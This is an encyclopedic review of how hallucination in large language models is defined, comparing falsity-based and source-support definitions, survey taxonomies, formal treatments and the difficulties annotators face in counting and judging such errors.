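# Defining Hallucination in Large Language Models: Broad Definitions, Definitions by Example, and the Problems with Each

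## Where the term came from and the two ways of defining it

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is, roughly, output that reads well but is false or has no support in the material the system was working from. The term is mostly used for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A chatbot hallucinates when it cites a research paper that doesn't exist and, on most accounts, when its summary of a news article includes an event the article doesn't mention. Researchers seldom dispute such plain cases, but they disagree about what the cases have in common. Much of the disagreement comes from the definition's two criteria, falsehood and lack of support in the source, because an output can meet either one without meeting the other.

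### How a language model produces text

An LLM is a program trained on text that answers a prompt by producing a likely continuation one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Karpathy (2015), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a blog post about an older kind of network that worked one character at a time, gives a small example. Suppose the whole training text is the word "hello", so the only possible letters are h, e, l and o. Given "h", the network scores each of the four letters as the next one. At first it gives 2.2 to "e", the correct letter, but 4.1 to "o". Training then slightly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, so that "e" scores a little higher next time, say 2.3, and the other letters a little lower. The same happens for "l" after "he", and so on through the word. Over a large text and many repetitions,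 the network's predictions come to follow the patterns of the text.

To write something new, the network runs the same prediction in a loop. It takes an opening, turns its scores for the next character into probabilities, picks a character at random in proportion to them, adds it to the text and repeats with the longer text. Today's LLMs have a different internal design and work with tokens instead of characters, but the loop is the same, with the user's prompt as the opening. No step checks whether the text is true. Developers can attach a search engine or give the model a document, which often helps, but the model still writes its answer by continuing text.

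Pretraining, the first stage of an LLM's training, produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion to a technical paper, points out that this text isn't labeled true or false. The model sees only examples of fluent language and has to approximate the language as a whole from them. It can learn spelling this way because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday, which follows no pattern. OpenAI compares the task to sorting photographs of pets. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but if the photographs were labeled with each animal's birthday instead, no program, however advanced, could learn to predict the date from the picture.

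*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a base model will make errors even if its training text contains none. It also predicts that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model will get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a base model has learned to simulate many characters, and later training brings out and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant. This training could teach the model to abstain, or admit that it does not know, but it often teaches it to guess instead. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same research, Vempala (2025) attributes this to scoring. If "I don't know" earns the same mark as a wrong answer, a model scores better by guessing. For example, a random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365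 tries, while abstaining never earns a point.

### From invented pixels to invented facts

In 2000, "hallucination" described something engineers wanted. *Hallucinating Faces* (Baker and Kanade, 2000) presented a program that took photographs of faces shrunk to 12 by 16 pixels and enlarged them to 96 by 128. Pictures that small lack details such as those of an eyebrow, so the program found the closest match for each part in a collection of sharp photographs of other faces and used it to predict the missing detail. "The additional pixels are, in effect, hallucinated," Baker and Kanade wrote. They meant this as a selling point, since the results were closer to the original photographs than those of a standard enlargement method. The program did worse than the standard method on other subjects, mostly outdoor scenes. A language model also fills gaps with whatever its training data make likely,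 and in both cases how welcome the result is depends on how often it is right.

Karpathy applied the word to generated text in 2015. He had trained a network on 96 megabytes of Wikipedia and was using it to generate imitation articles. One article linked to a page on a Yahoo site that did not exist, and he explained that the model "just hallucinated it". The network also made up timestamps and identification numbers, and another network, trained on a mathematics textbook, produced pages of bogus algebraic geometry. None of this bothered him, and he was more impressed that the first network had learned to close its brackets. It had not given anyone a wrong answer, since nobody had asked it a question.

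The term became a complaint when it was applied to systems built for practical tasks, such as translation. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) took the German sentence "Schaue um dich herum" ("Look around you") from a collection of film subtitles and gave it to translation systems trained on other kinds of text. A neural network trained on translations of the Koran returned "Take heed of your own souls", and one trained on software manuals and similar text returned "Switches to paused." An older, phrase-based system trained on medical text produced "Schaue by dich around", which is obviously useless. Koehn and Knowles worried that someone who wants only the gist of a foreign text would have no way to tell that a fluent English sentence is "hallucinated content".

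In the same year, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017), in *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, trained programs to write reports of basketball games from tables of statistics. In one report, of a game in Salt Lake City, the visiting Houston Rockets won "in front of their home crowd". They supposed that the language model assigned the phrase a high probability because it is a cliché of sports writing. The phrase was both incorrect and unsupported by the statistics. As long as these two faults occurred together, nobody had to decide which of them made the phrase a hallucination.

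For some years most researchers tied the word to the source, meaning the document, data or other material the model was given to work from. Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues (2018), in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used it for translations "completely untethered from the source material". Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, used it for captions that mention objects absent from the picture. (Histories of the term differ about where it started. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, credit a translation paper of 2019 with the original notion, and *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) dates the term to 2017. Both dates are too late for the word, and the first is too late even for its use as a complaint about translation.)

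Work on summaries then separated the two faults. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) defined a hallucination as any part of a summary that the document does not support, even if it is true. One of their test articles reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but did not give the year of the election. A program's summary mentioned the "2016 London mayoral election". The year was correct, but it was still a hallucination by their definition. They called it "extrinsic" because it came from outside the document, and they were willing to accept such additions if they were true and improved the summary. They also used the word in its older, approving sense when they wrote that open-ended writing, such as continuing a story, "requires the model to hallucinate text".

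Definitions of hallucination gradually stopped depending on a source text. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) defined it as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", but for question-answering systems they counted world knowledge as the source. This was a large concession, because it meant comparing a text with everything there is to know instead of with another text. After ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, millions of people typed in questions without providing a document, so the answers could be judged only by whether they were right about the world.

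Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for definitions of the term and found hardly any from outside computer science that predated ChatGPT's launch. Medicine and other fields then adopted the word, mainly for ChatGPT's errors. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) gives its main meaning for LLMs as "fabricated, unverifiable, or incorrect textual outputs". Researchers still use the older meaning too, and now often distinguish the two by speaking of faithfulness (agreement with the source) and factuality (agreement with the facts). The year in the Goldsmith summary counted as a hallucination in 2020, but it would pass today as a correct detail if a chatbot gave it in reply to a question.

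Some writers would rather drop the word "hallucination". Maleki and colleagues report that Østergaard and a co-author, writing in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*, object that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, whereas an LLM perceives nothing and its errors come from data and prompts. They add that the metaphor stigmatises people with schizophrenia by making their symptom a byword for malfunction. Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024), in *An Audit on the Perspectives and Challenges of Hallucinations in NLP*, cite other writers who favour "confabulation" or "fabrication" as more precise. In medicine, confabulation means filling gaps in memory with invented recollections, without intent to deceive, so the term at least concerns what someone says rather than what they see. But it is also a clinical term, which is why Maleki and colleagues prefer "fabrication". Ji and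 colleagues defend "hallucination" because hallucinated text, like a hallucinated voice, is hard to tell from the real thing. The critics have the stronger argument about perception. But a new name for the phenomenon would not solve the harder problem of defining it, since one definition of "confabulation" that Maleki and colleagues collected is a response that sounds plausible but is incorrect, which is what many people already mean by "hallucination".

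### A general condition or a set of instances

Maleki and colleagues gathered 333 definitions and found no agreement among them. Within translation alone, hallucinations were described as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate", and "abnormal and unrelated". These definitions differ in the condition they state. Definitions also differ in form, since some state a general condition and others point to examples.

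A broad definition states a condition for counting an output as a hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, describes hallucination as the generation of "unfaithful information that is not fully grounded or verifiable". A reader can apply this condition to any output, including kinds of error that no one has seen yet. But the reader must first decide what the information should be grounded in and who must be able to verify it.

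A definition by example lists concrete kinds of error and leaves the reader to generalize from them. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) explains what an incorrect fact is largely through examples: the claim by Google's chatbot Bard that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first images of a planet outside the solar system (earlier images existed), the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space, and the claim that Thomas Edison invented the internet. Readers can see that the last claim is wrong without a theory of grounding. But a new case will resemble the listed ones in some respects and differ in others, and the list does not specify which respects matter.

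Few texts use only one kind of definition. The taxonomy puts a short general description above its examples, and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) opens with both in the phrase "false information, such as references to non-existent article titles". It still matters which part defines the term, because the two can cover different cases. For example, a wrong total in a column of figures is false information but doesn't resemble an invented reference.

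### Three jobs for a definition

The quality of a definition depends on its purpose, and people want a definition of hallucination for at least three purposes. They want to recognise individual cases. They want to count cases, so they can compare two models or see whether a remedy has worked. They also want the word to pick out outputs with a common explanation, so that what they learn from some cases applies to the rest. A definition can serve the first two purposes without serving the third. For example, a hospital can use a thermometer to recognise fever reliably and count its feverish patients, but those patients may have different diseases.

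Examples work very well for recognizing hallucinations. Anyone who has seen Karpathy's made-up Yahoo link will recognize the next made-up link, though they may have to click it first.

Counting hallucinations requires a unit, such as the single claim or the whole answer, and a decision on every borderline case, which examples don't provide. A broad definition can provide both, but it may exclude the very cases that prompted the count. Wiseman and colleagues had people read sentences from the basketball reports and count how many facts the statistics supported and how many they contradicted. One program averaged 2.31 contradicted facts per sentence, and even the reports by human writers averaged 0.70. But a careful reader would have left the phrase about the home crowd, which Wiseman and colleagues had singled out as hallucinated, out of both counts. The statistics did not support it, and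 it is hard to see what in them would contradict it.

The third job is the hardest, and doing the other two well doesn't predict success at it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) starts from the observation that incorrect outputs "are not uniform in how they arise". Some wrong answers become right when the user rewords the question without changing its meaning, so the model was evidently able to reach the right answer. Others persist however the user words the question. A definition based only on incorrectness covers both kinds of error.

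The older cases differ at least as much. Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model gets a birthday wrong because the date follows no pattern and rarely appears in the training text. The sentence "Look around you" doesn't have this problem. Koehn and Knowles found that a network trained on film subtitles translated it perfectly, while one trained on the Koran failed because the sentence was so unlike its training data. The wrong birthday and the religious mistranslation are both fluent and wrong. A definition based only on those two features covers both errors, but it gives no reason to expect that a fix for one would help with the other.

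## Hallucination as false output

The simplest broad definition counts an output as a hallucination if it is false. Most versions add that it must sound plausible. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a plausible but false or misleading response generated by an artificial intelligence algorithm". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* uses the phrase "plausible falsehoods". In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) define it more loosely as text that is fluent but "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence". The part after "or" belongs to a different definition, which treats hallucination as unverifiable output.

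### The set of true statements

Researchers who prove theorems about hallucination need to state the condition mathematically. *LLM Lies* (Yao, Ning and colleagues, 2023) defines a response y as a hallucination if y ∉ T, where T is the set of all truths. Read literally, this definition is too broad, since a question, a greeting and a string of random letters aren't in T either. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* instead divides a set X of plausible strings into two disjoint sets, valid strings V and errors E, and defines a hallucination as a member of E that contains at least one plausible falsehood. "I don't know" belongs to V, so a model that abstains does not hallucinate.

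In the paper's opening example, the model DeepSeek-V3 is asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and is told to answer only if it knows. It answers 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in autumn, so all three answers belong to E. Even a reader who didn't know his birthday could tell that at least two of the answers belong to E, because the three dates differ.

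Longer answers are harder to classify. A biography with one wrong date falls into E, as does one with twenty, though the paper acknowledges that degrees of hallucination would be more natural here. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) pair each question q with a set F(q) of acceptable answers and call any response outside F(q) a hallucination. They concede that this formula compares strings of characters, so a correct answer in unexpected words also counts as a hallucination. For factual questions, they also require the response to contain at least one statement that isn't true. This shifts the judgment from the whole response to individual claims, which a human checker has to start with anyway.

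None of these formulas helps determine what belongs to T. In the experiments of *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the researchers control the set of true statements, so they know exactly which outputs fall outside it. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) avoids "the difficult problem of formalizing 'correctness' in our real world" by replacing truth with a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every prompt. A model hallucinates if its output ever differs from the one f assigns. Under this definition, even "I don't know" is a hallucination when f assigns the prompt a different output.

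Their proof that hallucination is inevitable depends on this freedom to choose f. Xu and colleagues take any list of models that a computer program could generate, which is enough to include all of today's LLMs, and pair each model with a different prompt. They then define the correct output for each prompt as something other than what its paired model produces, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. They extend the conclusion to the real world because their formal world is part of it. But the theorem guarantees only that there is a single f for which every model is wrong at least once. It doesn't show that the facts people ask about form such an f, so it doesn't follow that a model must get birthdays wrong.

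### The address of Sherlock Holmes

Outside mathematics, someone has to specify what a claim must agree with to be true. Liu and colleagues open their paper with a case where this matters. A model receives a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London, and a user asks where Holmes lives. The model answers that he is a fictional character and has no real address.

Liu and colleagues expect a researcher who works on summaries to call this answer a hallucination, because it contradicts the passage. A researcher who works on general question answering would not, because the answer is true. The answer has factuality but lacks faithfulness. The two researchers could agree on every fact about Holmes, the passage and the model and still disagree, because each has in mind a different standard of truth, meaning a different set T that a claim has to match.

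*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of how often models hallucinate, gives a similar case. A document states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where they took place according to the document, and the model says Paris. *HalluLens* calls this a hallucination even though the Games were in Paris. The case is easier than it looks because the user asked about the document. The answer amounts to a claim that the document names Paris, which is false by anyone's standard. The question about Holmes has no phrase like "according to the document", so the model has to guess whether the user is asking about the passage or the real London.

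### Sorting errors by what they conflict with

Two widely cited surveys respond to this problem by keeping several standards of truth and sorting hallucinations by the standard they violate. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations and divides each kind further. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conflicts with the user's input, with the model's own earlier text (which it calls the context) and with facts. The two schemes correspond roughly as follows.

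| The output conflicts with | Factuality and faithfulness scheme (Huang) | Input, context and fact scheme (Zhang) | Example from the surveys |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Faithfulness: instruction inconsistency | Input-conflicting | The user wants "What is the capital of France?" in Spanish, and the model replies that the capital is Paris |
| A document the user supplied | Faithfulness: context inconsistency | Input-conflicting | The document puts the source of the Nile in Africa's Great Lakes region, and the summary puts it in mountain ranges |
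| The model's own earlier text | Faithfulness: logical inconsistency | Context-conflicting | An answer about the commissioner of the NBA starts with Adam Silver and switches to his predecessor, Stern |
| Established facts | Factuality: factual contradiction | Fact-conflicting | Thomas Edison developed the first practical telephone |
| Nothing that anyone can check | Factuality: factual fabrication | Fact-conflicting | Building the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger" |

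Both schemes classify the answer about Holmes as a conflict with a supplied document. Huang and colleagues call this a conflict with the context, which is confusing because Zhang and colleagues use "context" for the model's own earlier text.

Most rows in the table don't require the output to be false. "The capital of France is Paris" is true, and it counts as a hallucination only because the user wanted a translation. A strict definition of hallucination as false output would include only the row about established facts and any false outputs in the other rows.

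Many outputs fit more than one row. Huang and colleagues illustrate logical inconsistency with a model that solves 2x + 3 = 11 by correctly reaching 2x = 8 and then concluding that x = 3. This conclusion contradicts the model's previous line, and it is also false, since half of 8 is 4. (Their discussion of the example misstates the model's answer as x = 4, which is the correct solution.) The switch from Silver to Stern also conflicts with both the facts and the model's earlier sentences.

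A worse problem is that the standards can conflict. Suppose the user attaches the document about Mars and asks only, "Where were the 2024 Olympics?" Answering "Mars" is a factuality hallucination, and answering "Paris" is a faithfulness hallucination. To avoid both, the model has to give both answers, for example by saying that the document names Mars but the Games were in Paris. This is probably also the most useful response, but neither scheme ranks the standards for when the model can give only one answer.

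The terminology is not settled either. The 2026 survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* still divides hallucinations into factuality and faithfulness types. But *FFE-Hallu* (2026), which tests whether models invent Persian idioms, uses "factual hallucination" for correct content that is missing from the source. This is nearly the opposite of what Huang and colleagues mean by a factuality hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* treats the number of overlapping schemes as a sign that researchers are still working out the categories.

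### False outputs that some researchers exclude

Bang and colleagues think both surveys were wrong to count factual errors as hallucinations. Their main example is a model whose training data end in September 2023. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics, it names the Tokyo Games of 2021, which was correct until the summer of 2024. If hallucination is false output, the model began to hallucinate that summer even though it had not changed. Huang and colleagues accept this and list outdated answers among the hallucinations caused by the limits of a model's knowledge. Bang and colleagues object that the answer agrees with everything the model learned. They add that the remedies differ, since a model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, but abstaining doesn't supply the current answer.

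Copied misconceptions raise the same issue. Many texts credit Edison with inventing the light bulb, although he improved on earlier designs, and a model trained on those texts will tend to repeat the claim. Huang and colleagues call this an imitative falsehood and count it as a hallucination, along with the Parisian tiger, which may not appear in any training text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* notes that many people instead define hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt. Its mathematical results hold for both definitions, but only because they assume error-free training text, in which no false output could be grounded. Real web text contains errors, so the claim about Edison is a hallucination if the term means false output, but not if it means ungrounded output.

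The definition also covers simple slips. DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats this as a hallucination. Two of its four authors had earlier written in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that mistakes about matters that follow a rule "may not be considered hallucinations at all", because people often class them as errors of reasoning or arithmetic. Falsity can't justify that distinction, since a wrong letter count is as false as a wrong birthday.

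Fiction is the clearest case of a false output that nobody wants to count. Nearly every sentence of a realistic novel is a plausible falsehood. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, therefore excludes "artistic or creative fiction" from its category of fabricated facts. Other deliberate falsehoods need the same exemption, such as the wrong options that a teacher asks a model to write for a multiple-choice quiz. The exemption is sensible, but it depends on what the user asked for, and no inspection of the statement or of the set T will reveal that. (Falsehoods that a model may itself know to be false are a separate problem, which calls for a definition that refers to the model's knowledge.)

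### True statements that mislead

The definition also leaves out some outputs that look like hallucinations. Reiter's 2025 blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* gives an example from his earlier research on computer-written sports reports. A report on a basketball game between the Memphis Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns reads, "Marc Gasol scored 18 points, leading the Grizzlies. Isaiah Thomas added 15 points". Thomas did score 15 points, but for the Suns. The sentence about him is literally true, yet most readers will conclude that he played for the Grizzlies.

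*A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems* (Thomson and Reiter, 2020) defines a context error as a phrase that leads readers to a wrong conclusion because of the text around it. Annotators found 418 errors in the 21 reports studied, of which only 19 were context errors, compared with 184 wrong numbers and 105 wrong names.

Misleading statements may be more common in advertising. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked crowd workers to mark errors in short promotional summaries of hotels written by LLMs. The workers marked 19% of the summaries as misleading, meaning that the summary took information out of context, and only 7% as contradicting the hotel's description. These figures are shaky because only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed 60 of the marked passages found no error in slightly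 over half.

Reiter concludes that any statement that leads a reader to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, "regardless of whether it is literally true or not". The original definition can cover most of these cases if it counts what a text implies as well as what it states. The report falsely implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies, so it would then count as containing a falsehood. But implications depend on the reader. A Suns fan would not be misled, so an annotator has to estimate what a typical reader would conclude, which is less certain than looking up a score.

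### Vague words and contradictions

The set condition also requires every claim to be either true or not, but claims in ordinary language don't always fit that division. Thomson and Reiter's annotators disagreed about the sentence "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" because some took "frontcourt" to mean three players and others two. A glossary did not reliably help, since annotators who already knew the word might not look it up. Reiter adds that calling a tourist attraction 10 kilometers away "close" might be true for a visitor with a car and false for one on foot. Schmidtová and colleagues decided not to count subjective praise such as "a local gem" as an error, although nothing in the hotel's description supported it. This is a reasonable rule for advertising, but it doesn't follow from any definition of falsity, so they had to add it.

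Reiter's list of borderline cases also includes contradictions. A summary of a medical consultation might state that the patient has no family history of bowel issues and also that the patient's father had colon cancer. One of these statements must be false, but a reader can't tell which. This case is less of a problem for the definition than the others because the summary as a whole is certainly false, just as at least two of the three birthdays given for Kalai were.

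### Severity

Reiter also complains that researchers treat all hallucinations as equal. If a summary of a consultation wrongly reports that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong treatment, whereas wrongly reporting that the patient's wife was vomiting probably has no effect. *Consultation Checklists* (2022) similarly instructs evaluators to label an incorrect statement in a medical note as critical if it creates a medical risk, for instance by pointing to a different diagnosis, and non-critical if its presence makes no difference. Reiter points out that a system with more hallucinations can therefore be better if fewer of them do damage.

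Schmidtová and colleagues estimated the damage for the 60 passages the experts reviewed. Of the 28 that contained real errors, 13 were unlikely to provoke a complaint from a hotel guest and 13 might provoke one. The other 2 were likely to lead to a demand for compensation or put the company's reputation at serious risk.

Two identical wrong answers can also do different kinds of harm. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, gave two versions of Meta's Llama 3 a multiple-choice question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. Both chose the same wrong answer. When the researchers shuffled the options, one version switched between answers, while the other kept choosing tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. A doctor who asked the first version twice might notice that something was wrong, but asking the second version again would only make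 the doctor more confident in the wrong answer.

Counting harmless falsehoods as hallucinations doesn't make the definition wrong, because they are still false. But anyone who counts hallucinations to choose between two systems will also need to consider how harmful those hallucinations are.

### Can people check it, and does it track harm?

Thomson and Reiter deliberately chose falsity as their standard. One program had no information about the Suns' next game but wrote that they would play the Celtics in Boston. Thomson and Reiter would not have counted this invention as an error if it had turned out to be right. (Whether a lucky guess should count as an error matters more for explaining hallucinations than for catching them.) They argue that readers of sports reports want to know what happened and don't care which table a fact came from. Checking against the world is also easier for annotators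 who know basketball, because they can use any website instead of searching the program's input.

The argument from harm is strong where people act on what a chatbot tells them. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites the case of Air Canada, which faced legal consequences after its chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares. A German court ruled in 2026 that Google is liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries, according to a commentary that Willison quotes on his blog. In either case, arguing that the model had faithfully reproduced its training data would have been a poor defense. The hotel study also offers some support, since statements that contradicted the hotel's description were the most likely to hurt the business. But harm doesn't always match falsity, as the examples of the vomiting wife and the misplaced Isaiah Thomas show in opposite ways.

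The argument that people can check whether output is false is strongest for short claims about well-recorded matters, but even these are expensive to check. Thomson and Reiter spent about $30 and half an hour of a researcher's time checking a 300-word basketball report. Of the 18 workers who took their qualifying task, 10 made no effort, 4 tried and failed, and only 3 went on to do the job. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800 on their unreliable annotations. Experts can also disagree about what is false. In *Human Evaluation and Correlation with Automatic Metrics in Consultation Note Generation* (2022), evaluators found incorrect statements in notes that human clinicians had written. The lead clinician agreed about one note but saw nothing wrong with another, and the researchers concluded that the task may not have a single correct answer.

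Some claims cannot be checked. Thomson and Reiter had a separate category for statements that would take too long to verify or that nobody could verify, such as claims about what the players were worried about during the game. Only 6 of the 418 errors fell into it, and Thomson and Reiter suspected that most such statements were false. But basketball is unusually well documented. A chatbot that answers questions about private lives, motives or obscure history will produce many more claims that are true or false without anyone being able to say which.

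## Hallucination as unverifiable output

Another group of broad definitions is based on what supports a claim, which a checker can examine even when they can't establish whether the claim is true. The best known is from Ji and colleagues, who define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A checker can apply this definition to a summary of a news article using only the summary and the article.

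Ji and colleagues divide unfaithful output into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic hallucinations, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. Their example is an article reporting that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that clinical trials of COVID-19 vaccines have begun. In a summary of this article, dating the Ebola approval to 2021 is an intrinsic hallucination. Stating that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine is an extrinsic one, because the article mentions trials but not China.

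"Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation" acknowledges that an extrinsic hallucination is "not always erroneous" and can make a summary more informative. Most researchers still treat such additions with caution because nobody can check them against the source. Tolerance for them is very low in summaries and reports written from data, and higher in casual conversation, where developers also want the system to be engaging.

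### What follows from the input

*The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) uses logic to make the idea of support precise. Its main example is a program that turns structured data into a sentence. The input specifies that x is a restaurant, its food is Italian and its price is low, and the program has to express all of this. A good output is "x is an affordable Italian restaurant".

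An output O follows from an input I, written I ⊨ O, if O is true in every situation in which I is true. The evaluator checks whether I ⊨ O, which fails if the output adds information, and whether O ⊨ I, which fails if the output omits information. If both checks fail, the evaluator also checks whether the input rules out the output, written I ⊨ ¬O. These checks give five possible cases.

The table shows these cases with the labels van Deemter derives from three earlier schemes. Dušek and Kasner (2020) ask only the first two questions. They call a failure of the first a hallucination and a failure of the second an omission. The other two schemes are the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction and Thomson and Reiter's error categories for basketball reports.

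| Output | Relation to the input | Dušek and Kasner's scheme | Intrinsic and extrinsic scheme | Thomson and Reiter's scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "x is an affordable Italian restaurant" | Match: I ⊨ O and O ⊨ I | No error | No error | No error |
| "x is an Italian restaurant" | Says too little: I ⊨ O, but not O ⊨ I | Omission | No label | No label |
| "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant" | Says too much: O ⊨ I, but not I ⊨ O | Hallucination | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
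| "x is a veggie restaurant" | Independent: neither follows from the other, and they don't conflict | Hallucination and omission | Extrinsic | Wrong word |
| "x is an affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Contradiction: I ⊨ ¬O | Hallucination and omission | Intrinsic | No label |

The last column is the least certain. Thomson and Reiter check claims against the world, so for them "veggie" is an error only if the restaurant isn't vegetarian, and the input doesn't show whether it is. Van Deemter notes that their scheme might instead class the veggie Italian restaurant as "non-checkable" and "Norwegian" as a wrong name.

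Each scheme groups together errors that carry different risks. Dušek and Kasner's scheme gives the same labels to the veggie restaurant and the Norwegian one. A vegetarian who trusts the first description may still find a vegetarian menu, since the input doesn't rule one out, whereas someone who wants Norwegian food will certainly be disappointed. The intrinsic and extrinsic scheme separates those two outputs but gives the same label to "x is a veggie restaurant" and "x is an affordable veggie Italian restaurant", although only the shorter one omits the cuisine and the price.

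That scheme also has no label for omissions, which can be the most dangerous errors. Van Deemter gives the example of a weather forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane, so listeners conclude there won't be one. Thomson and Reiter's categories merge errors in another way. If the input gives a temperature above 22°C, Van Deemter expects their scheme to class "above 21", "above 23", "below 25" and "below 22" all as wrong numbers. But if the input is right, "above 21" must be true and "below 22" must be false.

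His own analysis can go further by separating out sentences that are true whatever the facts, such as "x is Italian or not", and sentences that contradict themselves, such as "x is a veggie steak restaurant". The steak restaurant example comes closest in his analysis to the "nonsensical" output that Ji and colleagues include in their definition but don't cover in their two categories. But his analysis still groups some very different outputs together, such as "The cat is on the mat" and "x is a veggie restaurant", because both are independent of the input.

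Deciding whether one statement follows from another is a larger difficulty. Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C, and warns that a literal-minded checker would reject "wall-to-wall sunshine" because the weather data mention no walls. Even "Italian" and "Norwegian" contradict each other only on the unstated premise that a restaurant serves one cuisine. Onderková and Dušek, in *Checking for Implicit Assumptions in Data-to-text Generation*, report that automatic measures of faithfulness have limited reliability, especially for inferences. Calò (2026), in *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, a thesis that van Deemter co-supervised, applied a logic-based framework to texts generated from real data. Human annotators also struggled, reaching only low to modest accuracy depending on the subject, although language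 models showed some promise at the task.

### Questions that come without a source

The full analysis works only when the program is meant to express everything in its input. Van Deemter thinks it may extend to translation, where the two texts should be equivalent. It partly fits summaries, which should follow from the document but shouldn't repeat all of it.

Defining hallucination as output that can't be verified from the source doesn't work for open questions. If the prompt is the only source, every informative answer is an extrinsic hallucination, because it adds information that the prompt doesn't contain. For example, if a user asks a chatbot for Adam Kalai's birthday, the prompt supports the correct date no more than the three wrong ones that DeepSeek-V3 gave.

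Ji and colleagues avoid this result by treating world knowledge as the source for question answering. Van Deemter similarly asks whether the output is objectively true instead of whether it follows from the input. Both changes largely return to a definition based on falsehood, which has difficulty with claims that nobody can settle. Van Deemter doubts, for instance, that anyone can say objectively what is true in a political essay.

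Something similar happened in his pilot study of commercial advertisements, even though those texts did have an input. He encouraged annotators to overlook additions such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because a dissatisfied customer would have trouble proving them false in court. He acknowledges that this tests whether the text is likely to be true rather than whether it follows from the input.

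### Unverifiable by whom, with what, and when?

Whether a claim is verifiable depends on who checks it, what evidence they may use and when they check it. Readers disagree even when they only have to compare an output with a fixed source text, a test that seems not to depend on which careful reader does it or when. In *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, annotators judged whether a reference that gave the intended meaning supported each output, and they were split on 29–32% of the items.

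A source is rarely enough by itself to verify an answer. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) collected 20,000 answers to questions about images and had people mark every claim that the image didn't support. Annotators must mark "a beach in Thailand" when the image shows a generic tropical beach, even if the photograph was taken there. But they must accept that a street is in Paris if the Eiffel Tower stands in the background, although recognizing the tower takes knowledge from outside the image.

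The rule is sensible, but it relies on the annotator knowing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which the image doesn't show. Someone who knew the Thai coast well might recognize the beach just as easily, and would then have the same grounds for accepting "Thailand". Mickus and colleagues recognize that some inferences depend on the annotator's background, and their instructions address this with examples. Annotators should mark "teacher" in a description of a man unless the picture makes his job very clear, such as by showing him in front of a class.

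In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) define a hallucination as an unhedged statement that an expert in the subject judges to be incoherent, wrong or unverified. A statement is unverified if the response cites no source for it, or cites one that is insufficient to settle the claim. This covers much more than unverifiable claims. For example, anyone can look up who may vote in California, but a correct answer is still unverified if it has no citation.

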